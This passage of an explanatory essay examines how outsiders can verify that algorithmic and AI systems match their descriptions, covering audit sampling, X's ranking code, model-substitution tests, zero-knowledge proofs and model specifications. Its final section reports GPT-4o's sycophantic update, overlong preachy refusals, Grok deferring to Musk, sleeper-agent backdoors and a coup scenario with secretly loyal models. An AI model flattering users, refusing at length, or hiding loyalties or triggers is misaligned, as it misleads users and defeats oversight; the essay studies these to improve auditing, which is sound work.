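For 95% confidence of finding at least one departure, this probability must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

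*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*).

The numerator is about −3. When *e* is small, the denominator is about −*e*, so the tester needs roughly 3/*e* tests.

If a system departs from its description in 1% of cases, a tester needs about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one departure. If it does so in 0.1% of cases, the tester needs about 3,000, and a tester who stopped at 300 would miss the problem 74% of the time. In a city that decides 50,000 applications a year, a 0.1% rate would affect 50 households a year.

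Testing 300 times would probably reveal a departure rate of 1% or more, but finding no departures doesn't prove that the rate is zero. This assumes that the tester recognizes every departure. A tester who notices only half of them needs about 600 tests. Someone who saw only the normal-looking ratios from New York's DNA program would not have noticed any departures.

### Cases that nobody samples

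The formula works only if the tester samples from all the cases the system decides. Suppose that 4% of applicants for housing benefit are self-employed, and that the program wrongly refuses a quarter of them but treats everyone else correctly. It is wrong in 1% of all cases, so testing 300 applications drawn at random from all applicants would probably reveal the problem. But if the tester bases the test applications on payslips, none will describe a self-employed applicant. *e* is then zero among the cases the tester can draw, so no number of tests would reveal the problem.

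Knowing which applicants to test matters much more than running extra tests. A tester who suspected a problem with self-employed applicants could test them separately. The program is wrong about 25% of them, so 11 tests would give 95% confidence of finding an error.

Reading the code helps most in choosing which cases to test. If the program has separate instructions for self-employed people, a reader can see them and tell the tester to include some self-employed applicants. If the reader can establish that the program treats a whole class of applicants identically, one test is enough for that class.

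Testing is least useful against a secret trigger, an input that makes the program misbehave and that only the person who planted it knows. Random tests would almost never hit it, and reviewers can miss it too. Kroll and colleagues mention Juniper security devices in which unauthorized code went undetected for years, even though experts had reviewed the products.

### What each kind of access can settle

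Auditors of AI systems often get only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conclude that auditors can scrutinize a system much more with white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal calculations, and with "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and deployment details. They also conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the results.

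Each kind of access can settle different questions about a description:

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That the system departed from its description in a particular case | Why it did so, and what happens in untested cases |
| Code and weights | Which inputs the rule uses and how it treats them | Whether the operator uses this version |
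| Training data | What the developers trained the model to predict, and whom the data left out | How the finished model treats a particular person |
| Deployment records | Which version ran on a given day, with which settings, and who received the output | Whether the records are honest |

An outsider can more easily use a system's outputs to prove a description false than to prove it true. A single refusal that contradicts the housing office's description can refute it, but thousands of decisions that match the description would not prove that the office has no savings test.

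*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that an audit needs. It points out that such access yields concrete evidence about the specific system, whatever is inside, and that auditors can easily query an AI system many times. But its claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice is too strong. Auditors may test a different version from the one the public uses or choose unrealistic inputs, and a system can behave differently when someone is testing it.

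Outsiders may not even get full black-box access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that people who check commercial AI services usually see only a fixed interface and don't control the sampling settings or the internal logs.

An auditor could use deployment records to answer many of the questions that the other kinds of access leave open, but an operator can edit a log like any other file. Kroll and colleagues describe the common precaution of sending logs to a separate system with restricted access. The auditor then has to trust whoever controls that system, unless the operator can supply cryptographic proof.

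### X's ranking code

X has released code for its "For You" feed several times since 2023, so it is a good test of how much an outsider can learn from published code. In March 2023 the company, then called Twitter, published part of the program that ranked posts. The program predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added the results. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research and legal centre at Columbia University, could see from the weights that a predicted negative reaction, such as clicking "not interested", counted heavily against a post.

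NYU CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, found that key parameters, model weights and the data were missing from what X published. Readers could see how X combined its predictions, but they could not reproduce the predictions.

The code also contained labels that sorted authors into groups, including Republicans and Democrats. Fortune (2023) reported that comments in the code described the labels as "used purely for metrics collection", and that Musk said he hadn't known about them. At best, a reader could confirm that the published code did nothing else with the labels, but unpublished code might have.

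Musk promised regular updates. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that X soon changed the file of weights at least once, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, writes that the company never updated the code. The two sources may be counting different things as updates. Either way, the published version soon became a poor guide to the live feed.

In January 2026 X released code for a new system, in which a model based on xAI's Grok predicts users' reactions. Musk promised monthly releases with notes for developers, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. This release was less informative than the first in one respect, because X withheld the weights for different reactions "for security reasons". X also left out the trained model and its training data. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*,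 the computer scientist John Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said that nobody could really use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms, said that researchers had the code but not the model they needed to run the algorithm.

In May 2026, X added a pipeline that outsiders could run, according to its release notes (X, 2026). In July, Musk promised to publish the company's entire codebase "with no exceptions" and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that X was running the published code. Such a review could settle that question, which outsiders cannot settle by reading the code. Ten days later, X had not named any reviewers or explained how they would work, according to the Chinese technology news report *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (IT之家, 2026).

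X made its largest release on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that it included the working weights and the code that filters posts. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, put the new codebase at roughly 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. X also began letting users download a file showing whether it had applied any labels to their posts or account. The file is useful to someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts, but it is still X's own statement and not independent evidence.

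X still did not publish the live ranking model's trained weights or the prompts it uses to have an AI model label posts. It withheld the prompts to make the system harder to game, according to the personal blog onyxdigital.

The published weights do not determine the ranking without the missing model. In early December 2026, a predicted like had a weight of 0.708 and a predicted "not interested" a weight of −55.72. Suppose X's model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of clicking "not interested". Together, these predictions add 0.0708 − 0.0557 = 0.0151 to the post's score. If the chance of "not interested" is 0.2% instead, they lower the score by 0.0406. A change of 0.1 percentage points in one prediction can therefore move a post down the feed, and outsiders cannot reproduce the live model's predictions.

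Those weights come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. The weight for "not interested" had been −43.2 in August, so its size grew by 29% in under four months. Anyone relying on the August file would have had outdated numbers by late September.

Mick also found code that removes a post's points for predicted replies if X has labelled the post as fishing for them. He could not confirm that this code was in use, because one switch was missing from the public code. He guessed that it was, since X was unlikely to check the labels of 200 posts for every feed and then ignore them. His guess is reasonable, but X could also have been testing the feature before turning it on.

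### Audits of live feeds

Researchers can also study X without its code, by looking at what users see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues had about 800 users install a browser extension in February 2023, shortly before the first code release. They compared each user's ranked feed with a chronological feed of the newest posts from accounts the user followed. In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed.

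This is good evidence of what the ranking did to those users' feeds, but it doesn't show which part of the program was responsible. A formula that rewards replies could favour angry posts because people like to argue with them, but a separate rule that promoted certain accounts might have a similar effect.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara audited the feed before the 2024 American election with 120 test accounts, controlling whom each account followed. They found that new accounts saw a feed that leaned to the right by default. Test accounts make comparisons cleaner, but they may not behave like real users, and the feed responds to behaviour.

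Showing that X gives one person special treatment is harder still. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump for president. This was a larger rise than for the other accounts they examined. X may have changed its ranking to favour Musk. But his endorsement and the attempt to assassinate Trump that day were both major news, so more people may have wanted to read Musk's posts. Public view counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. A complete record of changes to the live system that week probably could.

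An auditor could test the published code more directly by running it on a user's data and comparing the result with the feed the user saw at the time. This would require the live model, the user's history, and all the posts X considered, including those it did not show. With only some of these, an auditor who found a mismatch couldn't tell whether X was running different code or the missing pieces had changed the result.

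### Which model is answering?

A simpler question is whether people who pay to use an AI model over the internet are getting the model they paid for. A provider may advertise a large model but send some requests to a cheaper one, either deliberately or by accident. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy of the advertised one, and a model from another family.

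If the developer has released the model's weights, a tester can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the provider's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). Models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model rarely give identical answers. The test therefore collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across the kinds of changes they tried. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

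The 11 providers weren't necessarily cheating. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that such tests compare a service with one reference setup, so an honest provider that changes its settings can look like one that has swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists some of these settings, such as the default instructions and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Providers usually don't document them.

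Even a low rate of false alarms can make a test's results hard to use. Suppose 10 of 100 services have swapped their models, and a test catches 77.4% of them but also flags 5% of the honest services. It would flag about eight dishonest services and four or five honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged services would be honest.

Other tests try to identify the model from patterns in its answers. *LLMmap* (2025), by Pasquini and colleagues, recognized 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight queries. *CertClaim* describes another method, which uses questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong in the same way. However, a retrained copy of the advertised model may keep the same patterns and pass, while a legitimate version with different settings may look more like another model.

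A provider can also make detection harder by swapping the model for only a small share of requests, which still saves money. If a tester could recognize each swapped answer, then by the earlier formula a provider that swapped the model for 5% of requests would probably be caught within 60 requests. But one answer rarely identifies a model, so testers have to compare many answers statistically. If a test compares averages, cutting the swapped share to a tenth of its size also cuts the difference in averages to a tenth, and the tester needs about a hundred times as many answers to detect it. *API-TAIL* instead uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model was to produce each answer, then looks for unusually improbable answers after allowing for temperature.

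These comparisons with a local copy are impossible if the developer keeps the weights secret, as the developers of the strongest models generally do. A tester can still compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. If the developer itself swaps the model, the tester may notice that its answers differ from older ones, but a change in settings could also cause that difference.

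## Can an operator prove that the system in use is the one described?

Testers have to infer from a system's answers which program produced them. The operator knows which program it ran and could supply evidence. Others should be able to check that evidence without trusting the operator, but some rules and most personal data have to stay secret. Kroll and colleagues worked out how to meet both requirements for public decisions, using cryptographic methods that researchers have since applied to large AI models.

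### The same rule for everyone

Kroll and colleagues want operators to be able to prove procedural regularity, which has four parts:

1. the operator used the same rule for every decision;
2. the operator fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whose cases it would decide;
3. anyone who has the rule and the inputs of a case can reproduce the decision;
4. no interested party controls the random numbers, if the decision uses any.

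If operators could write the rule after seeing the cases, they could tailor it to one person. Suppose the housing office knows that a troublesome tenant has four children and an income of €1,312. It could refuse every household with four children and an income between €1,310 and €1,315, and apply this rule to everyone.

Like consistency transparency, the part of design publicity that it most resembles, procedural regularity doesn't make an unfair rule fair.

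### Sealing a rule

A fraud team that inspects every claim of €300 or more may have good reason to keep that threshold secret. It can still publish a cryptographic commitment, which, like a sealed envelope, fixes the rule without revealing it.

The team runs the rule through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Once the string has appeared in a newspaper, the team can't change 300 to 500 and claim that the rule is the same.

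Hashing "300" alone would not keep the figure secret for long, because a claimant could hash every number from 1 to 10,000 and see which one matched. So the team adds a long random number, called the opening key, to the file before hashing it. To open the commitment, the team reveals the rule and the key. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and compare the result with the hash in the newspaper.

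The team might still seal nonsense, or later say it has lost the key. People would know that something was wrong, but not what the team had done. While the envelope stays closed, a claimant learns nothing about her own case.

### Proving a statement without revealing anything else

A zero-knowledge proof deals with both problems because it lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common classroom example uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the balls differ, without telling him which is which. Ben puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and then asks Ana whether he did.

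If the balls differ, Ana can always tell whether Ben swapped them. If they were identical, she could only guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Ben ends up convinced that the balls differ, though Ana has told him only whether he swapped them, which he already knew.

Proofs about programs also rely on challenges that the operator can't predict. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the operator writes the program's calculation as a large set of equations, commits to the intermediate values, and answers random challenges about them. One common technique checks a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In practice, software usually derives the challenges from a hash of the proof so far, so the operator can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

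### From the sealed rule to a decision

With these two tools, the fraud team would proceed as follows:

1. Before any claims arrive, it publishes a commitment to its program.
2. For each claim, it publishes one commitment to the claim's data and another to the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed program, run on the sealed data, gives the sealed decision.
4. If someone challenges the decision, a court or auditor can order the team to open all three commitments.

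Suppose the team inspects a woman who claimed €420. It can give her the opening keys for her own data and decision, so she can check that the recorded claim is €420 and the recorded decision is "inspect". The proof shows that the sealed program produced that decision from that data. She can also compare her proof with those of other claimants. If the proofs all refer to the same commitment, the team used the same program for all of them.

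The claimant doesn't see the threshold, but she can work out that it is at most €420. If enough claimants pooled their results, they could narrow it down to within a few euros. The proof reveals no more than the decisions do, but it can't prevent claimants from making these inferences.

Operators can also prove facts about the rule. To show that an applicant's district does not affect the decision, the housing office's program could decide each application again, once for each other possible district, and the proof could cover all of these runs. The office would not have to reveal anyone's address.

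Commitments also make it harder to replace an approved program without anyone noticing. Kroll and colleagues note that American officials have often replaced certified voting software with updated versions that nobody had certified. New York's crime laboratory similarly added the 97% rule to its DNA program after a state commission had approved the program. If the laboratory had published a commitment to the approved version and issued a proof with every result, it could still have changed the program. But the later proofs would have referred to a different commitment, and a defence expert could have asked why.

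### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply the protocol to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the State Department granted 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that sent few immigrants to the United States. A program put the applicants from each country in random order, and the department screened as many as it needed from the top of each list. Some applicants suspected that the department favoured certain people. Winners could face reprisals at home from people who took a win as evidence that the winner secretly worked for American agencies.

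The 2012 diversity visa lottery gave applicants better grounds for distrust. Nearly 15 million people applied, according to VOA's *US Apologizes for Visa Lottery Error*. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) reports that the department had switched from a commercial program that had worked for years to a new one from a contractor. The contractor tested whether the program selected the right number of people from each region, but not whether the order was random. Because of a coding error, 98% of those selected had applied on the first two days. The department cancelled the results and ran the lottery again. According to IEEE Spectrum's *US State Department Diversity Lottery Fiasco Root Causes Explained*, about 22,000 people had thought they won, and some of them sued without success.

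Publishing the code could have helped someone find that error, but it would not have ruled out favouritism. The program took new random numbers from the operating system each time it ran, so each run produced different winners. Kroll and colleagues point out that a reader of the code can't tell whether the announced winners came from a single run or somebody ran the program several times and picked the result they liked.

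With 50,000 visas for nearly 15 million applicants, an average applicant had about one chance in 300. An official who wanted a friend to win could have run the program about 900 times and had a 95% chance of getting at least one list of winners that included the friend. A computer can do that many runs quickly, and that list would have looked like any other.

The remedy is to calculate all the random numbers from one short starting value, called a seed. The same program with the same seed and the same applications always gives the same winners, so an auditor can repeat the draw. The department must also be unable to choose the seed.

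In a small example, the department picks the number 7 and publishes a commitment to it. After applications close, someone draws a ball numbered 5 at a public ceremony. The seed is the last digit of 7 + 5, which is 2. The department fixed its number before the draw, and the people at the ceremony didn't know what it was, so neither side could steer the result. A real seed would be much longer, because with only ten possible seeds the department could work out all ten lists of winners in advance.

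The department would also have to commit to the program and the list of applications before the ceremony. Otherwise it could wait for the seed and then move a friend's application to a winning position. Finally, it would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applications and seed gave the announced results, without revealing applicants' names.

Physical draws can go wrong too. The 1969 American draft lottery favoured some birth months over others. An employee of an association of state lotteries went to prison after he installed software on the machine that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest combining numbers from several sources, such as the ceremony, independent organizations and the applicants. If each contributor has to commit to a number before seeing the others, one honest contributor is enough to make the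 seed unpredictable.

None of this would have prevented the 2012 error. The department could have produced a valid proof that its faulty program had run as written. Someone would still have had to compare the program with the law, so the redesign includes an audit of the code.

### Proofs for learned models

Proofs about large AI models were not feasible when Kroll and colleagues wrote, because a model's answer can take trillions of arithmetic operations and the proof has to account for all of them. The table gives results from 2025 and 2026, reported by Xia and colleagues, by *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), and by Solberg (2026) in *Sable*. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

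| System | Model | What the proof covers | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One pass through the model | 21.8 seconds | CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | A whole generated answer | Up to 86 tokens a minute | CPU server |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of the 163 parts of one run | 1,259 seconds | CPU server |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | All of a 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds | One GPU |
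| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | About 111 tokens of text a second | One GPU |

The set-ups differ too much to rank the systems, but progress has been fast. In 2024 the leading system, zkLLM, took about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. On newer hardware, Sable proves a pass of a model more than twice the size, over twice as much text, in about a ninth of the time.

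Proving is still much slower than running the model. Proving tokens with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. At Sable's price, a chat service with a billion users could hardly afford to prove every message, but a government agency could easily afford to prove its decisions on housing benefit.

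Many public systems are also far smaller than a language model. Proving one of Cnaf's risk scores, for example, should take a tiny fraction of the work in the table. For such systems, the computation required is probably not the main obstacle.

Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models do rounded arithmetic that can vary from one machine to another. The whole-number version and the original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. A provider that answered customers with the original but ran proofs on the whole-number version would be proving facts about a system its customers don't use. The proofs also leak a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that secret weights would be exposed after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

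FlashProve does keep the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. But Solberg points out that its default check covers only a single token. An optional check covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Neither check covers the random selection among likely words, and a reply the provider cut short would pass as complete.

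Checking only some of the calculation saves a lot of work. *Seal, Then Sample* makes the provider commit to all 163 parts, then proves two fixed parts and three random ones. If the provider swapped the whole model, checking almost any part would reveal it, but if it tampered with only one part outside the fixed two, the random checks would have about a 2% chance of finding it.

Developers can also prove some things about training. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves each step of a limited kind of retraining, but proving a step takes about a thousand times as much computation as running it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses less computation by proving only how well the finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. The paper estimates the total time by adding up timings of separate operations on artificial data, and does not yet demonstrate a full audit of a real model.

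All of these are research systems. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of this kind, and judged the overhead far too high for commercial use with the most advanced models. Sable and FlashProve have appeared since and weaken that judgement, though neither is a commercial service. Zero-knowledge proofs of simpler statements have been in everyday use for years, for example to hide payment details in the digital currency Zcash.

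### Letting the hardware vouch for the software

A cheaper method, hardware attestation, is already on the market. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it, the computer chip measures the software when it starts and signs the measurement with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The chip also keeps the machine's owner from reading or altering the program while it runs. A remote user can compare the signed measurement with the one they expect before sending any data.

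Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing with this protection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the central limitation as a lack of multi-GPU support, but the Blackwell systems have that support. Anthropic was still researching and building its own version when it published *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*.

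Users have to trust the chip's maker and its design. Attackers can sometimes extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) noted that Nvidia did not claim its protection would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Physical attacks matter more here than in most uses of the technology. A bank that rents a cloud server mainly fears outsiders, but someone checking an operator's description suspects the operator, who may have the machine in its own building.

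Attestation also identifies only the file the computer runs, which is usually different from the source code people read. A program called a compiler translates the source code into that file, and compiling the same code twice can produce different files because of details such as the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published code gets the same file and therefore the same measurement. The Tor Browser and much of the Debian operating system have reproducible builds. If the source code must stay secret, a trusted body can review it and sign a statement giving the hash of the file it approved. A learned model's weights don't need compiling, so the operator can hash them directly.

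If the housing office published its code with a reproducible build and ran it on attested hardware, an adviser could confirm that the server was running the published code. Musk's outside reviewers could have checked X's feed the same way if X had designed its servers for it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a system processed its data correctly doesn't show that the data were true. If the tax office reports the wrong income for a tenant, the housing office can still prove that it processed that figure correctly. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues say in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) that cryptography can't solve this problem, and they leave it to auditors, contracts and court orders. The tenant can catch the error if she gets the keys to her own data, but nobody can make the same check for an invented applicant. The State Department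 could have added fake entries to its visa lottery and given any place they won to whomever it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to rule out.

The rule may also fail to serve its stated purpose. Spain's BOSCO program refused the electricity discount to people who were legally entitled to it, and the ministry could have issued a valid proof with each refusal that the program had followed its rule. A program can only prove statements precise enough to write as code. Bamberger and colleagues give the example of banking rules that demand "sufficient" reserves, which somebody must first turn into a number. A purpose such as "to improve housing services" can't be translated this way, so no proof could confirm or refute that a system serves it.

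Some decisions may never go through the system. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that every tax audit should come with a proof that a certified program selected the taxpayer. Someone an official had picked by hand would then notice the missing proof, but a friend the official had spared would have no reason to complain. To expose favours, the agency would have to publish commitments and proofs for everyone, including the people it didn't audit, and somebody would have to check that the list was complete.

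Proofs also stop at the output. If the housing office passes its near-threshold cases to inspectors, every proof remains valid.

Proofs could also make secrecy too easy. Bamberger and colleagues warn that agencies may offer a narrow proof where they could have disclosed more, and that auditors who see less will make fewer unexpected discoveries. For example, a defence expert learned by reading the DNA program's code that it didn't use every locus. Nobody outside the laboratory would have thought to ask for a proof that it did. An operator with no good reason for secrecy should publish the rule and use proofs only to show that it followed the rule.

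Commitments also make mistakes harder to correct. An office that finds it has been mistakenly comparing gross income with the threshold must publish a new commitment before it can decide cases properly. That delay is worth accepting if the office can make the correction openly and quickly, so it needs a procedure for corrections from the start.

### Who would check the proofs?

Hardly any housing applicants could check a zero-knowledge proof, and most would have no reason to find one convincing. The procedure is meant to remove the need to trust officials, but it might seem only to require trust in cryptographers instead.

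However, not everyone has to check a proof themselves. Kroll and colleagues suggest that people can rely on a body they trust to do it. A tenants' union, a newspaper and an opposition party could each hire an expert to check the same published proofs, and a single competent, honest checker could expose a false one. An ordinary audit protects outsiders less, because usually only the auditor sees the evidence. Checking also takes little computation. One of Sable's proofs for a 4,096-token sequence can be verified in 19 seconds on a single processor core.

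Establishing what the proof shows is harder. An expert has to confirm that the equations represent the program, that the program follows the published rule, and that the checking software has no serious bugs. Few people can do these checks, but each version of a system needs them only once, whereas a tester has to keep sampling decisions. FlashProve's protocol has a machine-checked proof of soundness, but the software that implements it has only been tested.

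A mathematical proof can't by itself make people trust those who check it. People who suspect a visa lottery winner of spying are unlikely to change their minds because of a proof from the American government. They might listen to a local organization that contributed a number to the draw and had its own expert check the result.

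## Do AI developers' accounts of their models match what the models do?

A provider may be able to prove that an answer came from the model it advertised, but the proof doesn't show how that model behaves. Nobody wrote the rule that a large language model follows, just as nobody at Cnaf chose the weights in its risk score. Cnaf could at least publish its weights in a form people can read, but a large language model has billions of weights, and even its developer cannot work out the rule by reading them.

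Developers therefore describe their models in two other ways, by stating how they want a model to behave or by reporting how it behaved in tests. Training doesn't always produce the behaviour the developer wanted, so even a sincere statement of intent can be wrong about what the model does. Accurate test results can still mislead people about situations the developer did not test.

### What developers publish

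A behaviour specification sets out how a developer's models should respond to people. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Developers also use these documents in training, where other models grade responses against them, so a specification partly causes the behaviour it describes. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a much longer text that explains its reasons. The new text covers the models Anthropic offers to the general public, and Anthropic acknowledges that some models it trains for specialized uses don't fully fit it.

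A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. A published prompt can be exactly accurate because the model receives this text word for word. A system card accompanies a new model and summarizes the tests that the developer and others ran on it.

A risk report argues that a developer's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, breaks this argument into numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. It also covers models Anthropic had not released. Developers publish some of these documents voluntarily, and laws in several places now require others.

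Even an accurate system prompt may explain little of a model's behaviour. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization, and it began publishing Grok's prompts. Two months later, users noticed that a new version of Grok searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. The programmer Simon Willison examined the system prompt and found no instruction to do this. xAI later explained that the model had reasoned that it was xAI's product and searched for the company's or Musk's views so that it could match them. This behaviour came from the model's training, so reading the prompt would not have helped anyone predict it.

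### Hidden loyalties

Grok's deference to Musk seems to have been an accident, but a developer could also deliberately train a model to serve its chief executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use such models to seize power, once AI systems surpass top human experts at tasks like weapons development and strategic planning. The head of an AI company might direct its existing systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to the next, until an army bought robots with this hidden loyalty that passed its security tests and later took part in a coup.

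Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write rules against assisting coups into their models' specifications and share the specifications with others. The case for sharing them resembles Kant's test. An executive could not publish the instruction "obey me even when the law forbids it", because staff, customers and the government would object. If he had to publish all of a model's instructions, he would have to drop this one or hide it in a second prompt or a secret change to the training, either of which an employee might notice and report.

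Publishing an AI system's specification works best against loyalties that are open within an organization, such as a ministry's order that its AI systems put the minister's commands first. It does little by itself against a secret loyalty, because a dishonest developer would leave the loyalty out of the published specification.

The loyalty might also appear only in situations that testers never create. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. If a specification had required secure code, a tester who never gave the year as 2024 would have concluded that the model followed it.

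Davidson and colleagues therefore want several independent groups to test each model, and auditors to examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much such access matters. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only question the model failed. The teams knew there was something to find, so an auditor who didn't know whether a model had a hidden objective would have a harder job.

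### Testing models against their developers' rules

It is easier to test whether a model follows its published rules in ordinary conversation. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) split documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write prompts testing each statement, kept 20 per statement, and gave the resulting 2,360 prompts to 16 models from six developers. Other models then judged whether each response complied with the statement.

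Their main measure sets a deliberately low bar by testing how often a developer's model satisfies the developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic's model did so in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results, so the scores do not seem to come mainly from lenient self-grading.

Ahmed and colleagues chose the prompts to produce a mixture of compliant and non-compliant responses, so these figures do not mean that OpenAI's model breaks the rules in a quarter of everyday conversations. Google's score is weak evidence that the company broke a promise, because the rules came from a 2022 paper about Sparrow, a research chatbot, and the models tested were versions of Gemini. All these models are now old, and Anthropic has since replaced the constitution that Ahmed and colleagues used.

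There is clearer evidence that a deployed model broke its developer's rules. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. The update made it much more inclined to flatter users and agree with them, which OpenAI's specification prohibited. Ahmed and colleagues recount that OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals in training. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after many users had complained.

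### Broken rules and unclear rules

A low score can mean that a model broke a clear rule or that the rule was badly written, and Ahmed and colleagues found examples of both. OpenAI's specification told models to keep most refusals to a sentence and never to preach, a rule that judges could apply easily. GPT models usually complied, while Claude models often wrote long refusals with comments that could seem judgmental. This shows that a precise rule can separate models that follow it from models that don't, although Claude's refusals didn't contradict Anthropic's own description of its models, since Anthropic had never promised to follow OpenAI's rule.

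Another OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. When a prompt described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant for giving instructions. The models broke the rule as written but did what OpenAI presumably wanted. OpenAI should rewrite the rule, since retraining the models to obey it could lead to deaths.

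Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for unclear rules on a much larger scale. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set one value against another. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting that says, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs. A model can follow the instruction or protect the company from a bad decision, but it can't fully do both.

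The researchers sent more than 300,000 such requests to 12 models, five from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one each from Google and xAI. They scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and used the standard deviation of the scores to measure how much the models disagreed. They expected the models to disagree most where their developers' rules gave little guidance.

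They then checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, using a majority vote of three judges from different companies. The table gives results for random requests and for requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. "Flagged" means the judges considered a response non-compliant or couldn't clearly tell whether it complied.

| Requests | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
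|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

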